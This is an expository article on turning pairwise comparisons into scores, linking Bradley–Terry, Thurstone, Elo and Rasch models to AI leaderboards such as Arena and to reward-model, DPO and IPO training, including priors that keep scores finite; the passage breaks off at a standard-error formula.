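# Scoring AI outputs from comparisons: lessons from sports ratings and psychometrics

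## How comparisons are turned into scores

A paired comparison is a judgement of which of two things is better, heavier, stronger or more appealing. Psychologists have collected such judgements since the 1920s, for things as different as handwriting and opinions on capital punishment. A chess game or tennis match produces the same kind of data, with two competitors and usually one winner. The problem is to turn many separate results into one number per item that shows both the items' order and how far apart they are.

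AI developers use such numbers in two ways. Public leaderboards rank large language models, the systems behind chatbots, by which of two answers people prefer. Companies also train new models on records of which answer a person or another model chose. Much of this work uses a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, and that the mathematician Ernst Zermelo had already worked out for chess tournaments in 1929. Chess federations, sports statisticians and designers of school tests met many of the same difficulties decades earlier and have methods for dealing with them. Whether those methods help with AI depends at least as much on the data as on the formula.

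### The Thurstone and Bradley–Terry models

The American psychologist L. L. Thurstone started from the fact that judgements waver. Someone who looks at the same handwriting specimen twice may form a slightly different impression each time. In the model that Thurstone published in 1927, every item has a score, the impression it makes varies around that score along a normal bell curve, and the judge picks whichever item makes the stronger impression at that moment. The simplest version lets all items vary by the same amount, independently of each other. The difference between two impressions then follows a bell curve too, and the chance that A beats B is

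P(A beats B) = Φ(s(A) − s(B))

Here s is an item's score, and Φ(z) is the share of the area under a standard bell curve that lies to the left of z. One unit on the scale is the standard deviation of the difference between two impressions.

Bradley and Terry gave every item a positive strength g, and made its chance of winning equal to its share of the two strengths:

P(A beats B) = g(A) / (g(A) + g(B))

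If the score s is the natural logarithm of g, the same formula becomes

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s(A) − s(B)))) = σ(s(A) − s(B))

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. The log-odds of a win, meaning the logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing, then equal the difference of the two scores.

Suppose A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time, which are odds of 3 to 1 in each case. Under the Bradley–Terry model, score differences add, so odds multiply. The model therefore predicts that A beats C with odds of 9 to 1, or 90% of the time, even if the two have never met. Thurstone's model gives 91%, and data in this range can hardly distinguish the two models. Their predictions differ more when matches are lopsided. If four 75% steps separate two competitors, Bradley–Terry predicts one upset in 82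 matches, while Thurstone's model predicts about one in 287.

In both models, predictions depend only on the differences between scores. Adding 5 to every score changes no prediction, so analysts fix the zero by convention, for instance by making the scores sum to zero. A Bradley–Terry score measures an item only relative to the others in the set, so an item can score high even if everything in the set is poor.

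Both models also make strong assumptions. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, a survey by Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), describes one consequence. If A has at least an even chance of beating B, and B has at least an even chance of beating C, then A's chance of beating C must be at least as high as the larger of those two chances, so neither model can fit a rock-paper-scissors pattern. These assumptions greatly reduce the number of values needed. A set of 427 items has 90,951 possible pairings, each of which could have its own win rate, but either model describes them all with 426 free numbers.

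### Fitting the scores

Analysts use the formula in reverse to estimate scores from results. For any candidate set of scores, the formula gives the probability of each recorded result, and the product of these probabilities is the likelihood of the whole record. Analysts then choose the scores that make this product as large as possible, a method called maximum likelihood.

Suppose A won three of four matches against B. If A's true chance of winning each match were 60%, the probability of three wins and one loss in a given order would be 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.086. At 90%, it would be 0.073. The probability is highest at 75%, where it is 0.105.

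With more items, the results can be inconsistent. Suppose B also wins three of four matches against C, while A and C split four matches evenly. No scores reproduce all three records, because scores that fit the first two would give A a 90% chance of beating C. The best-fitting scores give A about a 58% chance of beating B, B the same chance of beating C, and A about a 67% chance of beating C. Under those scores, A's expected number of wins across its eight matches is 5, which is how many it won. Fang and colleagues show from the condition for a maximum that, at the best fit, every item's expected wins equal its actual wins.

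If A and C had met forty times instead of four and again split the matches evenly, the compromise would have been different. So when the formula doesn't fit the data exactly, the scores depend partly on how often each pair met. An item that has won every comparison has no finite best-fitting score, because the likelihood keeps rising as its score rises.

### Elo ratings

The physicist Arpad Elo designed the rating system that chess federations use. It keeps a running score and corrects it after each game. The expected result for player A, with ratings R, is

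E(A) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R(B) − R(A)) / 400))

and after the game

new R(A) = R(A) + K × (S − E(A))

where S is 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss, and K is a step size that the federation sets. With K at 20, a player who is 100 points ahead has an expected result of 0.64. A win adds about 7 points, a draw costs about 3 and a loss costs about 13.

Elo's formula for the expected result is the Bradley–Terry formula in different units. Every 400 points of rating difference multiplies the odds by ten, so one unit of log-odds is about 174 points.

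| Chance of winning | Odds | Log-odds | Elo points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 64% | 1.8 | 0.58 | 100 |
| 73% | 2.7 | 1.00 | 174 |
| 75% | 3 | 1.10 | 191 |
| 90% | 9 | 2.20 | 382 |
| 99% | 99 | 4.60 | 798 |

The Elo update has a statistical basis. When player A's score rises slightly, the log-likelihood of one result changes at the rate S − E(A), so the Elo correction is a small step uphill on the same surface whose peak is the maximum-likelihood solution. Fang and colleagues describe it as an online form of stochastic gradient ascent, a step-by-step method that engineers also use to train neural networks. Elo takes one step per game and does not revisit earlier games, so its ratings depend on the order of the matches. They also lack a measure of uncertainty, which a successor system called Glicko supplies.

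### Test questions as opponents

Item response theory (IRT), the set of models that test designers use, looks at first like a different subject. Nobody compares anything; people answer questions and get them right or wrong. But its simplest member, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960, is

P(person answers question correctly) = σ(ability − difficulty)

The Rasch model is the Bradley–Terry model with a question as the person's opponent. A correct answer counts as a win for the person and a wrong answer as a loss. A person whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly.

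Under the Rasch model, if exactly one of two test-takers got a question right, the odds that it was the first are e raised to the first's ability minus the second's. The question's difficulty cancels out, leaving a Bradley–Terry comparison between two people who never faced each other. An AI benchmark (a fixed set of questions with known answers) therefore also contains comparisons between AI models, although nobody set their answers side by side.

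But every comparison is between a person and a question, and there are often far more of one than the other. Fang and colleagues note that this imbalance can make it hard to estimate all the abilities and difficulties jointly by maximum likelihood.

### Arena: a league table of AI models

The best-known leaderboard built on comparisons is Arena, a website that opened in April 2023 as Chatbot Arena and later took the name LMArena. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes how the site collects votes. A user types any question, and two models answer side by side with their names hidden. The user can vote for the better answer, choose "tie" or "both are bad", or continue the conversation until one model is better. The designers asked for comparisons because they saw no good way to get a large crowd of strangers to apply the same marking scheme.

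The procedure is much the same today. According to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, the site reveals both names after the vote and draws new models for the next response. Arena's *FAQ* adds that only votes cast while the models are anonymous count towards the rankings, so votes from a second mode, in which users choose the models, are excluded.

Arena first published Elo ratings and then replaced them with Bradley–Terry scores, which Chiang and colleagues considered better for statistical estimation. The change seems right because Elo gives recent games more weight. That suits chess players, who improve or decline, but a particular version of an AI model should stay roughly the same after its release. Chiang and colleagues also weight each vote by the inverse of the probability that the site would draw that pair of models. Without the weights, when results from different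 pairs conflict, the scores would mainly reflect the pairs that the site draws often.

The plain Bradley–Terry model does not allow for ties. One can count a tie as half a win for each side, as Elo does with draws, or use one of the extensions from around 1970 that give ties their own probability. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, a catalogue entry for a public set of 128,287 Arena battles, codes a tie as one half. Votes for "both are bad" are harder to handle because they carry information about absolute quality, which a difference between two scores cannot represent.

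According to the same catalogue entry, a prompt almost never recurs across different pairs of models. Each vote compares one pair of models on one question, and a model's score pools its results across whatever questions users happened to ask.

Arena's text leaderboard listed 427 models and 9,241,799 votes on November 22, 2026 (Arena, 2026). Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was first with a rating of 1,527, seven points above the runner-up. Arena produces these ratings by multiplying its coefficients by 400 and adding 1,000, a step it calls "purely cosmetic". On the chess scale, a seven-point lead means winning 51% of the time. The gap across the whole table is much larger. In a version from a few days earlier, ratings ran from 953 to 1,526, which gives the top model a 96% chance of beating the bottom one. The number of votes per model ranged from 819 to 194,909.

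Companies take these numbers seriously. Constantin (2026) reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that every major laboratory uses the leaderboard and that Arena's paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualized revenue.

### Reward models: a score for every answer

Developers also use comparisons in training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they first fine-tune a language model on good examples. The model then generates two answers to each of many prompts, and people mark the better one. From these pairs, the developers train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the reward. They then adjust the language model so that its answers get higher rewards.

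The items are now individual answers. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the standard loss, the quantity that training makes small. For a prompt x it is

loss = −ln σ(r(x, better answer) − r(x, worse answer))

averaged over all pairs, where r is the reward. This is the Bradley–Terry likelihood with its sign reversed, so making the loss small and making the likelihood large are the same thing. If the network gives both answers equal rewards, the loss on that pair is 0.69. It falls to 0.29 if the better answer leads by 1.1, a predicted chance of 75%, and rises to 1.39 if the better answer trails by as much. The size of the correction follows the same rule as in chess, one minus the predicted chance of the result that occurred, so a surprising label moves the network more than an expected one.

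Arena fits a separate score for each AI model, whereas a reward model computes each answer's score from the text. The reward model is usually the fine-tuned language model with one extra layer on top, and training fits its parameters to all the pairs together. It can therefore score an answer that nobody has compared with another.

The zero point is also less fixed for a reward model than for a leaderboard. Adding the same constant to every leaderboard score leaves the predicted preferences unchanged. Rafailov and colleagues prove that a reward model's predicted preferences stay the same even if a different constant is added for each prompt. So if an answer to a question about cooking gets a reward of 2 and an answer to a question about tax gets 1, the comparisons don't show that the first answer is better. Any comparability across prompts comes from the network and any normalization the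 developers apply.

### Training on the pairs directly

Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues began with the usual goal of the final training stage, which is to maximize

average reward − β × (distance from the reference model)

The reference model is the language model before this stage. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the probabilities of answers have moved, and β sets the strength of the penalty for that movement. The penalty is needed because a reward model is accurate only for text roughly like its training text.

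This goal has an exact solution. The best language model takes the reference model's probability for each answer, multiplies it by e^(reward/β), and rescales so that the probabilities for each prompt sum to one. The rescaling factor Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer, which makes it very expensive to estimate. But the equation also works in the other direction. Write q for the number of times likelier an answer has become under the trained model than under the reference. Then

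r(x, answer) = β ln q(answer) + β ln Z(x)

The troublesome term depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for both answers in a pair, and the Bradley–Terry formula uses nothing but the difference. It cancels. What remains is a loss in which the language model's own probabilities play the part of the reward:

loss = −ln σ(β ln q(better answer) − β ln q(worse answer))

Training on this loss raises the probability of the better answer and lowers that of the worse one, with larger updates for pairs that the model currently gets wrong. When Rafailov and colleagues left out this weighting, the language model could degenerate.

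For example, when β is 0.1, an implied preference of 75% requires the ratio between the two q's to reach 3^10, or 59,049. If all of the change falls on a better answer of 200 tokens (words or pieces of words), each token becomes only about 6% more likely on average.

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on controlling sentiment, summarizing and dialogue, using language models of up to 6 billion parameters. They found it at least as effective as existing methods, including the usual reinforcement learning. DPO removes a network from the process but keeps the Bradley–Terry assumption, so any fault in treating preferences as differences of scores remains.

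### How much data stands behind each score

Leaderboards and reward models use the same formula, but their comparison records are very different. The counts below come from datasets that Fang and colleagues list. Each comparison counts once for each item in it.

| Dataset | Items | Comparisons | Comparisons per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| NBA basketball | 30 teams | 72,600 | about 4,800 |
| Chatbot Arena (an early extract) | 53 AI models | 136,000 | about 5,100 |
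| ATP tennis | 1,800 players | 130,000 | about 140 |
| Top-level chess | 8,600 players | 65,000 | about 15 |
| HH-RLHF (answers for training reward models) | 320,000 answers | 160,000 | 1 |

By this measure, Arena is more like a basketball league than like chess. Its models have long records, and chains of shared opponents connect them, so they can all be placed on one scale. Methods that use each competitor's record, such as a correction for newcomers or a running estimate of uncertainty, can be applied to Arena's data with little change.

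HH-RLHF, a public dataset of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, contains about 160,000 pairs of answers, each compared once. Scores fitted to one pair alone would put the winner infinitely far above the loser, and no chain of results links one pair to the next. Fang and colleagues point out that the missing links do no harm when one shared function produces all the scores, because the task is then to learn that function rather than estimate each answer's strength separately. But a chess method that adjusts a player's rating using that player's past games can't be applied directly, because the answers have no past games. To be useful here, it has to act on something that many pairs share, such as the network, the loss or the choice of which pairs to label. Methods for unequal judges may be easier to apply, since the same person often labels many pairs, which gives a long record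 from which to detect a careless labeller.

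## Mathematical results on sparse and one-sided records, and the priors that repair them

Under the Bradley–Terry model, an unbeaten competitor has no finite best-fitting score, and the fit can also fail when every competitor has both won and lost. In 1957 Lester Ford published the exact condition for a finite and unique solution, which is that however the competitors are divided into two groups, someone in each group has beaten someone in the other. Newman (2022), in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, states the same condition as a path of wins from every competitor to every other, as when A has beaten B, B has beaten C and C has beaten A.

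Suppose A and B have each beaten the other once, and so have C and D, but A and B have won all their matches against C and D. Raising the scores of A and B by one point each doesn't change the predictions for A against B or C against D, but it makes every result between the two pairs more probable, so the likelihood goes up. Each further point raises it again, so no finite set of scores maximizes the likelihood. If the two pairs had never met, the same change would not affect the likelihood, and infinitely many sets of scores would fit equally well.

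A record shows separation when it is so one-sided that the best-fitting score differences are infinite, and ordinary software can fail to detect this. Kosmidis and Firth (2018), in *Jeffreys-prior penalty, finiteness and shrinkage in binomial-response generalized linear models*, fitted the model to 262 games from the start of the 2014–15 NBA season, by which time the Philadelphia 76ers had lost all 17 of theirs. A standard routine scored Philadelphia at −19.24 relative to the San Antonio Spurs, with a standard error of 845, and gave no warning. That score implies that Philadelphia would beat San Antonio about once in 230 million games, but it only reflects where the routine stopped searching. Because the standard error is so large, a routine significance test finds no evidence of a difference between the two teams, even though San Antonio had won 13 of its 17 games.

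Some researchers avoid this problem by deleting competitors. Newman dropped three of 66 vervet monkeys from a study of dominance, and a few players from a large set of chess games, so that the rest met Ford's condition. This did no harm because Newman was testing computing speed. On a leaderboard, it would remove the newcomers that people most want to see rated, such as a new AI model that has yet to lose. An AI model that answers every benchmark question correctly has the same problem under the Rasch model.

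### How sparse the comparisons can be

Ford's condition applies to results already collected, but someone planning comparisons needs to know how many to collect. The standard analysis assumes that each pair of n items is compared with probability p, independently of the other pairs. The expected number of items with no comparisons is about n × e^(−pn), which falls below one only when p exceeds (ln n)/n. Each item therefore needs roughly ln n opponents on average. With far fewer, some items will have no link to the rest, and no method can place them from comparisons alone.

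Surprisingly few pairs need to be compared. Arena's text leaderboard has 427 items, so ln n is about 6 and the threshold is around 1,290 of the 90,951 possible pairs, or 1.4%. Fang and colleagues trace how successive proofs lowered the requirement. In 1999, a proof that the largest error among all the scores shrinks to zero as n grows required every pair to be compared. A 2019 proof reduced the required fraction of pairs to the order of (ln n)/n for maximum likelihood with a penalty on extreme scores. For plain maximum likelihood, the requirement had fallen to the order of (ln n)³/n by 2020, which for 427 items is still about half of all pairs, ignoring constants. A 2022 proof reduced that to the order of (ln n)/n as well.

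These theorems require more than a connected set of comparisons. An item that wins 90% of its matches has a 53% chance of being unbeaten after six, so a set of comparisons at the threshold can easily connect every item and still violate Ford's condition. The proofs avoid this by limiting how far apart the true scores can be as n grows. They also assume random pairing, but real records are often clustered. Tennis players mostly meet others of their own era, and a new generation of AI models may mostly be compared with one another. Fang and colleagues describe newer results in which the error depends on how well the clusters connect. A million extra votes within a cluster do little to improve the estimate of its distance from another cluster if only a few votes link the two.

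### Penalties on extreme scores

The usual repair is a prior, an assumption about the scores that pulls them toward moderate values. The simplest is the ridge penalty. Instead of the log-likelihood alone, the analyst maximizes

log-likelihood − (λ/2) × (sum of squared scores)

As an unbeaten item's score rises, the likelihood flattens while the penalty grows faster and faster, so the best score is finite. Using this penalty gives the same scores as assuming beforehand that scores follow a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 1/λ, then picking the most probable scores given the results.

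In *Tractable Ridge Regression for Paired Comparisons*, Varin and Firth (2024) choose λ by calculating it from the results, without refitting the model. They take pairs of comparisons that share an item and count how often that item won both or lost both. If all items were equally strong, this would happen half the time. The rate rises towards two-thirds as the items differ more in strength. In the Thurstone model, for example, a rate of 60% gives a λ of 1.24, which corresponds to scores with a standard deviation of about 0.9.

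An older repair, which David Firth published in 1993, needs no tuning. Maximum likelihood tends to place scores too far apart, and Firth designed his correction to remove most of that bias. It adds to the log-likelihood half the logarithm of the determinant of the information matrix, which measures how much information the planned comparisons would give about the scores if those scores were the true ones. Lopsided matches give very little information, so this term falls without limit as the scores move apart. Kosmidis and Firth proved that the corrected estimates are always finite, provided that the comparisons connect all the items, and that the correction moves the predictions toward even odds. For two players, it is equivalent to giving each half an extra win. Because the estimates and their standard errors are always finite, the usual confidence intervals will always miss a true difference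 that is large enough.

Varin and Firth compared the methods on simulated tournaments with 20 to 60 competitors, fitting each to the early rounds and predicting the rest. With 20 competitors and few rounds, plain maximum likelihood predicted worse than a forecast that ignored strength. Firth's correction clearly improved predictions in most settings, and ridge did best throughout. Ridge assumes normally distributed strengths, but its results hardly changed when a few simulated competitors were far stronger or weaker than a normal distribution would predict.

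### Invented games and Whelan's four requirements

Kenneth Butler, a sports fan, was early to use a prior that other fans could understand. In 1993 he posted ratings of American college hockey teams to a mailing list. *Prior Distributions for the Bradley-Terry Model of Paired Comparisons* (Whelan, 2017) describes his method as giving each team half a win and half a loss against a fictitious team of fixed strength.

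Newman derives one whole win and one whole loss in a different way. If nothing is known about a competitor, one might regard every probability of beating the average player, from 0 to 1, as equally plausible. The prior on the score is then a logistic curve, similar in shape to a normal one, with the same formula as the likelihood of one win and one loss against an average player. Phelan and Whelan (2017), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Bradley-Terry for Applications in Major League Baseball*, compare it to a normal prior with a variance of about 3.3, which is a standard deviation of 1.8 in log-odds, or about 315 Elo points. If two newcomers meet under this prior, one win gives the winner a 74% chance of winning again, and five straight wins give 90%.

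Whelan set four requirements for a prior in a rating system. It should treat all teams alike. Swapping all wins and losses should only change the sign of the scores. The prior's total probability should be finite, which rules out treating every score from minus to plus infinity as equally likely. Adding a team that has not played should not change what the prior implies about the others. The normal prior behind ridge meets all four requirements, and so do invented games against a fictitious team, because both give each team its own independent distribution.

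Adding invented games between every pair of real teams fails the requirement about new arrivals. The prior behind Firth's correction fails it too, at least in the form Whelan examined, which assumes a balanced schedule. In Whelan's example, two teams are about to play each other twice. If they are the only teams in the league, the prior gives a 25% chance that they win one game each. If a third team joins without playing anyone, the chance drops to about 22%. With an unbalanced schedule, the prior would no longer treat all teams alike. Such faults are tolerable in a basketball league with 30 fixed teams, but people who run a leaderboard that adds models every few days may not want old scores to move just because a new model was added.

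### Pseudo-games and the phantom player

In June 2026 the Harvard statistician who devised Glicko worked out both kinds of invented game in detail. Glickman (2026), in *Regularization in Paired Comparison Models via Pseudo-Games and Phantom Players*, first gives every competitor δ wins and δ losses against every other. The number δ is usually a fraction, and one can choose it by answering a simple question. If A has beaten B once, and nothing else is known about either, how likely should another win be? Call the answer q. Then

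q = (1 + δ) / (1 + 2δ), so δ = (1 − q) / (2q − 1)

If an analyst thinks one win should imply a 75% chance of another (q = 0.75), δ is 0.25/0.5, or 0.5. The estimated chance of another win is then 5.5/6, about 92%, after five straight wins and 99% after fifty. Maximum likelihood gives 100% in both cases. If q is 0.99, δ is 1/98, and the estimate after five straight wins is 99.8%.

The calibration is exact only when there are just two players. In a league, A and B also get invented games against everyone else, which pull both toward the middle. With 30 teams, a δ of 0.5 and one real game, the winner's estimated chance of winning again is 53% instead of 75%. On a board of 427 models, the same δ would give each model 426 invented games, while the least-compared model on Arena had only 819 real votes. δ could be made smaller as the league grows, but then the question about q no longer has a fixed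 answer.

Glickman's second method adds a phantom player, an artificial competitor with a fixed score of zero, and gives each real competitor ρ wins and ρ losses against it. Newman's prior is the case where ρ equals 1. Each competitor has 2ρ invented games, regardless of how many others join. The phantom also sets the zero of the scale, which pseudo-games do not, and links groups that have never met. Two leagues without a shared opponent get about the same average score because of the prior, not because of evidence that they are equally strong.

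For scores near zero, both methods behave almost exactly like ridge. They differ from ridge for exceptional competitors, because the pull of a ridge penalty grows in proportion to the score, whereas the pull of the phantom's games levels off. An outstanding competitor therefore keeps more of its lead than it would under ridge.

Glickman tried all three methods on the 2025 Major League Baseball season, which had 30 teams and 2,430 games. Every team had won and lost many times, so ordinary scores existed. To set the strength of each prior, Glickman repeatedly fitted the model to nine-tenths of the games and checked its predictions for the remaining tenth. The best values were 1.26 for δ and 40 for ρ. Both priors are strong, equivalent to adding about 73 and 80 invented games per team, respectively, to the 162 real ones.

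| Method | Milwaukee Brewers | Colorado Rockies | Chance that Milwaukee beats Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 0.386 | −0.979 | 80% |
| Ridge | 0.240 | −0.580 | 69% |
| Pseudo-games | 0.263 | −0.643 | 71% |
| Phantom player | 0.258 | −0.629 | 71% |

The order of the teams changed little, although the Philadelphia Phillies overtook the Toronto Blue Jays under all three priors. The three sets of scores are so similar that an analyst can choose whichever method is most convenient. The values of δ and ρ are large because even the best baseball teams lose often and a season's record exaggerates the differences between teams. AI models differ far more (the top model on Arena has about a 96% chance of beating the bottom one), so values tuned on baseball would pull their scores too close together. A phantom player with a ρ of 1 would barely change the score of a model with thousands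 of votes. It would mainly help in a model's first hours on the board, or in a narrow category with few votes. Glicko instead gives newcomers a large starting uncertainty.

### A pair of answers judged once

Most pairs used to train reward models are judged only once, so a table with a separate score for each answer would fail Ford's condition. A reward model scores all answers with one shared function instead, so the right test for it is the more general definition of separation that Kosmidis and Firth use.

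A simple reward model adds up weighted features of an answer, such as its length and its politeness. The data are separated if some set of weights scores the winner above the loser in every pair. Multiplying those weights by any number above one then widens every gap and lowers the loss, so no finite weights are best. If every set of weights scores the loser above the winner in at least one pair, the best weights are finite, even if nobody judged any pair twice. Suppose length is the only feature, the two answers always differ by one unit, and the longer one wins 70% of the time. The best weight is the log-odds of 70%, which is 0.85, and no prior is needed.

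A large network often has enough parameters to rank every training pair as labelled, including those labelled wrongly. The data are then separated, and no finite parameter values minimize the training loss.

### Why DPO's penalty does not limit the gap

Direct preference optimization (DPO) has this problem too, even though its objective includes a penalty for moving away from the reference model. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024; first posted in 2023) shows that the penalty stops working when preferences are deterministic, meaning that one answer always wins. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a win with probability 1 requires an infinite reward gap. The exact solution behind DPO takes the reference model's ratio of the better answer's probability to the worse one's and multiplies it by e^(gap/β), where β sets the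 strength of the penalty. An infinite gap makes this factor infinite however large β is, so the worse answer ends up with a probability of zero.

The loss function leads to the same conclusion. Let h be the logarithm of that factor, so h measures how far training has moved the two answers apart relative to the reference model. The DPO loss on the pair, −ln σ(βh), keeps falling as h grows, so no finite h minimizes it. A larger β only reduces the h needed to reach a given loss.

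Human preferences are rarely deterministic, but a single label makes them look that way. If 80% of people prefer an answer, one label records a win rate of either 100% or zero. With three labels, all three will still favour that answer about half the time. Many pairs are closer than 80/20. Nath, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning*, found that the two answers had equal scores in about 17% of the pairs in UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. Treating either answer in those pairs as a certain winner adds a difference that the scores don't show.

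Azar and colleagues argue that ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback suffers less from this in practice. Developers regularize the reward model, and its training keeps the rewards finite. A finite gap between rewards is still finite after dividing by β, so the penalty still constrains the policy in the next stage. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model.

### A squared loss with a finite target

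The alternative that Azar and colleagues propose, identity preference optimization (IPO), changes the quantity that training maximizes. When the Bradley–Terry model holds, the usual methods in effect maximize the log-odds of winning, which have no upper limit. On that scale, going from a 99% to a 99.9% chance of winning is worth as much as going from 50% to 91%. IPO maximizes the probability of winning itself, minus the same penalty. A probability cannot exceed one, so there is a point beyond which moving further from the reference model costs more than it gains. For one labelled pair, the loss becomes

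loss = (h − 1/(2β))²

The loss counts each label in both orders. The target for h is 1/β when the better answer comes first and zero when the worse one does, so the overall target is halfway, at 1/(2β). If β is 0.1, the overall target is 5, so the better answer's probability should rise by a factor of e^5, or about 148, relative to the worse one's. If β is 1, the factor is only about 1.6. Increasing h beyond the overall target raises the loss.

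When several people judge the same pair, the target depends on how much they agree. If a share p of them prefer the first answer, the squared loss is smallest when h is (2p − 1)/(2β), so a 75% majority produces half the gap of a unanimous vote. When each pair has only one label, every pair has the same target, whether the better answer was excellent or only slightly less bad than the other.

Azar and colleagues consider a case with two possible answers, where one always wins and the reference model gives each a 50% probability. IPO gives the winner 62% when β is 1 and 99% when β is 0.1, while DPO gives it 100% at any β. They also ran a small training experiment with three answers and one comparison per pair, all consistent with a single order. DPO put all the probability on the top answer at every β they tried, while IPO stayed close to the reference model when β was large. These experiments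 involve no language model, so they check the algebra but give little evidence of how large the effect is in practice.

*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that IPO's squared loss, like DPO's loss, restrains only the ratio between the two answers' probabilities. If both probabilities fall tenfold, the loss stays the same, although the model has moved far from the reference.

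### Label smoothing as pseudo-games

Engineers have another way to keep gaps finite, called label smoothing. Instead of telling the network that the better answer wins with certainty, they set its chance of winning to 1 − ε, for some small ε. If d is the difference in reward between the better and the worse answer, the loss is

−(1 − ε) ln σ(d) − ε ln σ(−d)

Glickman's pseudo-games give almost the same expression. One real win, plus δ invented wins and δ invented losses, has the loss

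−(1 + δ) ln σ(d) − δ ln σ(−d)

Dividing the second loss by 1 + 2δ gives the first, with ε = δ/(1 + 2δ). This rescales every pair's loss by the same factor, so it does not move the minimum. For a pair judged once, label smoothing is therefore exactly a pseudo-game prior, and 1 − ε is Glickman's q. A δ of 0.5 corresponds to smoothing of 0.25, and a δ of 0.125 to smoothing of 0.1.

The equivalence makes the choice of ε less arbitrary, because a developer can base it on how often a second person would agree with the first label. The limit can still be loose in DPO, where d equals βh. With smoothing of 0.1 and a β of 0.1, the best-fitting ratio between the two answers' probabilities changes by a factor of 9^10, or about 3.5 billion, compared with 148 for IPO.

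The two methods have different effects when several people judge the same pair. Pseudo-games add a fixed amount to the record, so their influence fades as real judgements accumulate. Smoothing alters every label, so if a share p of the real judgements favour an answer, it moves the estimate to p + ε(1 − 2p), however many judgements there are.

| Record of the pair | Maximum likelihood | Pseudo-games (δ = 0.5) | Label smoothing (ε = 0.25) |
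|---|---|---|---|
| 1 win, 0 losses | 100% | 75% | 75% |
| 5 wins, 0 losses | 100% | 92% | 75% |
| 50 wins, 0 losses | 100% | 99% | 75% |
| 4 wins, 1 loss | 80% | 75% | 65% |
| 40 wins, 10 losses | 80% | 79% | 65% |

Pseudo-games are clearly better for repeated judgements, since fifty unanimous people should count for more than one person. Smoothing also does not correct for careless labelling, which persists as more data is collected. Random mistakes already pull the observed share toward one half, and smoothing pulls it further in the same direction.

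The difference also matters when nobody judges a pair twice. Suppose there are a thousand different pairs, the only difference the network can detect between the two answers in each is that one is correct, and the correct answer always wins. Together these results are strong evidence that people prefer correct answers. But if the developer adds half a win and half a loss to each pair, that makes a thousand pseudo-games, and the predicted preference stays at 75%. Pseudo-games are attractive in sport because their influence fades as real games accumulate. Here it doesn't fade, because each new pair brings its own pseudo-game. To make it fade, the developer would have to fix the total number of pseudo-games or reduce ε as the dataset grows.

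The phantom player is harder to apply to AI outputs. Comparisons determine the rewards for each prompt only up to an additive constant, and pseudo-games don't change this because they depend only on differences in reward. A phantom answer with a reward of zero on every prompt would fix these constants, but it would require assuming that the typical answer is equally good for every prompt.

### Weight decay, early stopping and shared parameters

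Many training runs use none of these priors explicitly. Instead, other parts of the training procedure keep the rewards finite, and some resemble a prior more closely than others.

Weight decay, a penalty on the squared parameters of a network, comes closest. In a table with one parameter per item, it is exactly ridge. In the linear model, it is a normal prior on the weights. In a deep network it still restrains the parameters, but how much that limits a difference in reward depends on how the layers combine, so a developer cannot easily translate it into a statement about wins. It also pulls the parameters toward zero rather than toward those of the reference model. If the loss is an average over all pairs and the decay stays constant, the penalty is as strong relative to the loss with a million pairs as with a thousand, so it doesn't fade with more data either.

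Early stopping works because the reward difference between two outputs grows slowly. Suppose training can change one pair's reward difference d freely, starting from zero. The push on d is one minus the predicted chance of the recorded result, so it weakens as d grows, and after t units of training d + e^d equals t + 1. The predicted chance of the recorded result is about 90% at 10 units, 99% at 100 and 99.9% at 1,000, so stopping at 10 affects this pair much like smoothing of 0.1. A pair with five unanimous judgements moves faster and ends up about 1.6 further apart in log-odds, so early stopping, unlike smoothing, gives some weight to extra evidence. But the strength of early stopping as a prior depends on the learning rate and on how easily the network learns each kind of pair, and nobody chose it to represent a belief about preferences.

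Sharing parameters across answers is the strongest of these restraints and the least like a prior on a table of players. The reward for each answer then depends partly on the labels for similar answers. If similar pairs have conflicting labels, no setting of the shared parameters can fit them all, and the fitted rewards stay finite. In a table, a ridge penalty or phantom player keeps the rating of an item with no comparisons exactly at the centre, but a shared network can give an unjudged answer any reward, depending on what it has in common with the judged answers.

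*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) constructs an example in which DPO can choose only from a restricted set of reward functions. DPO can then extrapolate wrongly to responses outside the data and lower the probability of the preferred responses inside it. Nath and colleagues describe the same risk for language models, whose probabilities must add up to one, so the probability that judged answers lose can go to text that no one ever preferred. They regard early stopping and lower learning rates as ad hoc remedies. Smoothing and the squared loss don't remove the risk, since both limit the gap between two judged answers but place no limit on a third. A leaderboard has no such third competitor because it rates only models that someone has compared, but developers build reward models to score answers that nobody has compared. The next stage of training then raises the probability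 of whichever answers score highest.

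## Mathematical results on uncertainty: error bars, Glicko and ranks

A prior gives every item a finite score, but luck can still put that score well off the mark. If two equally good models meet 100 times, one or the other will win at least 60 of the votes about 6% of the time, which looks like a lead of 70 Elo points. The standard error measures the typical size of such accidents. For m comparisons between two items, where one wins each comparison with probability p, the standard error of their score difference in log-odds is about

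1 / √(m × p × (1 − p))

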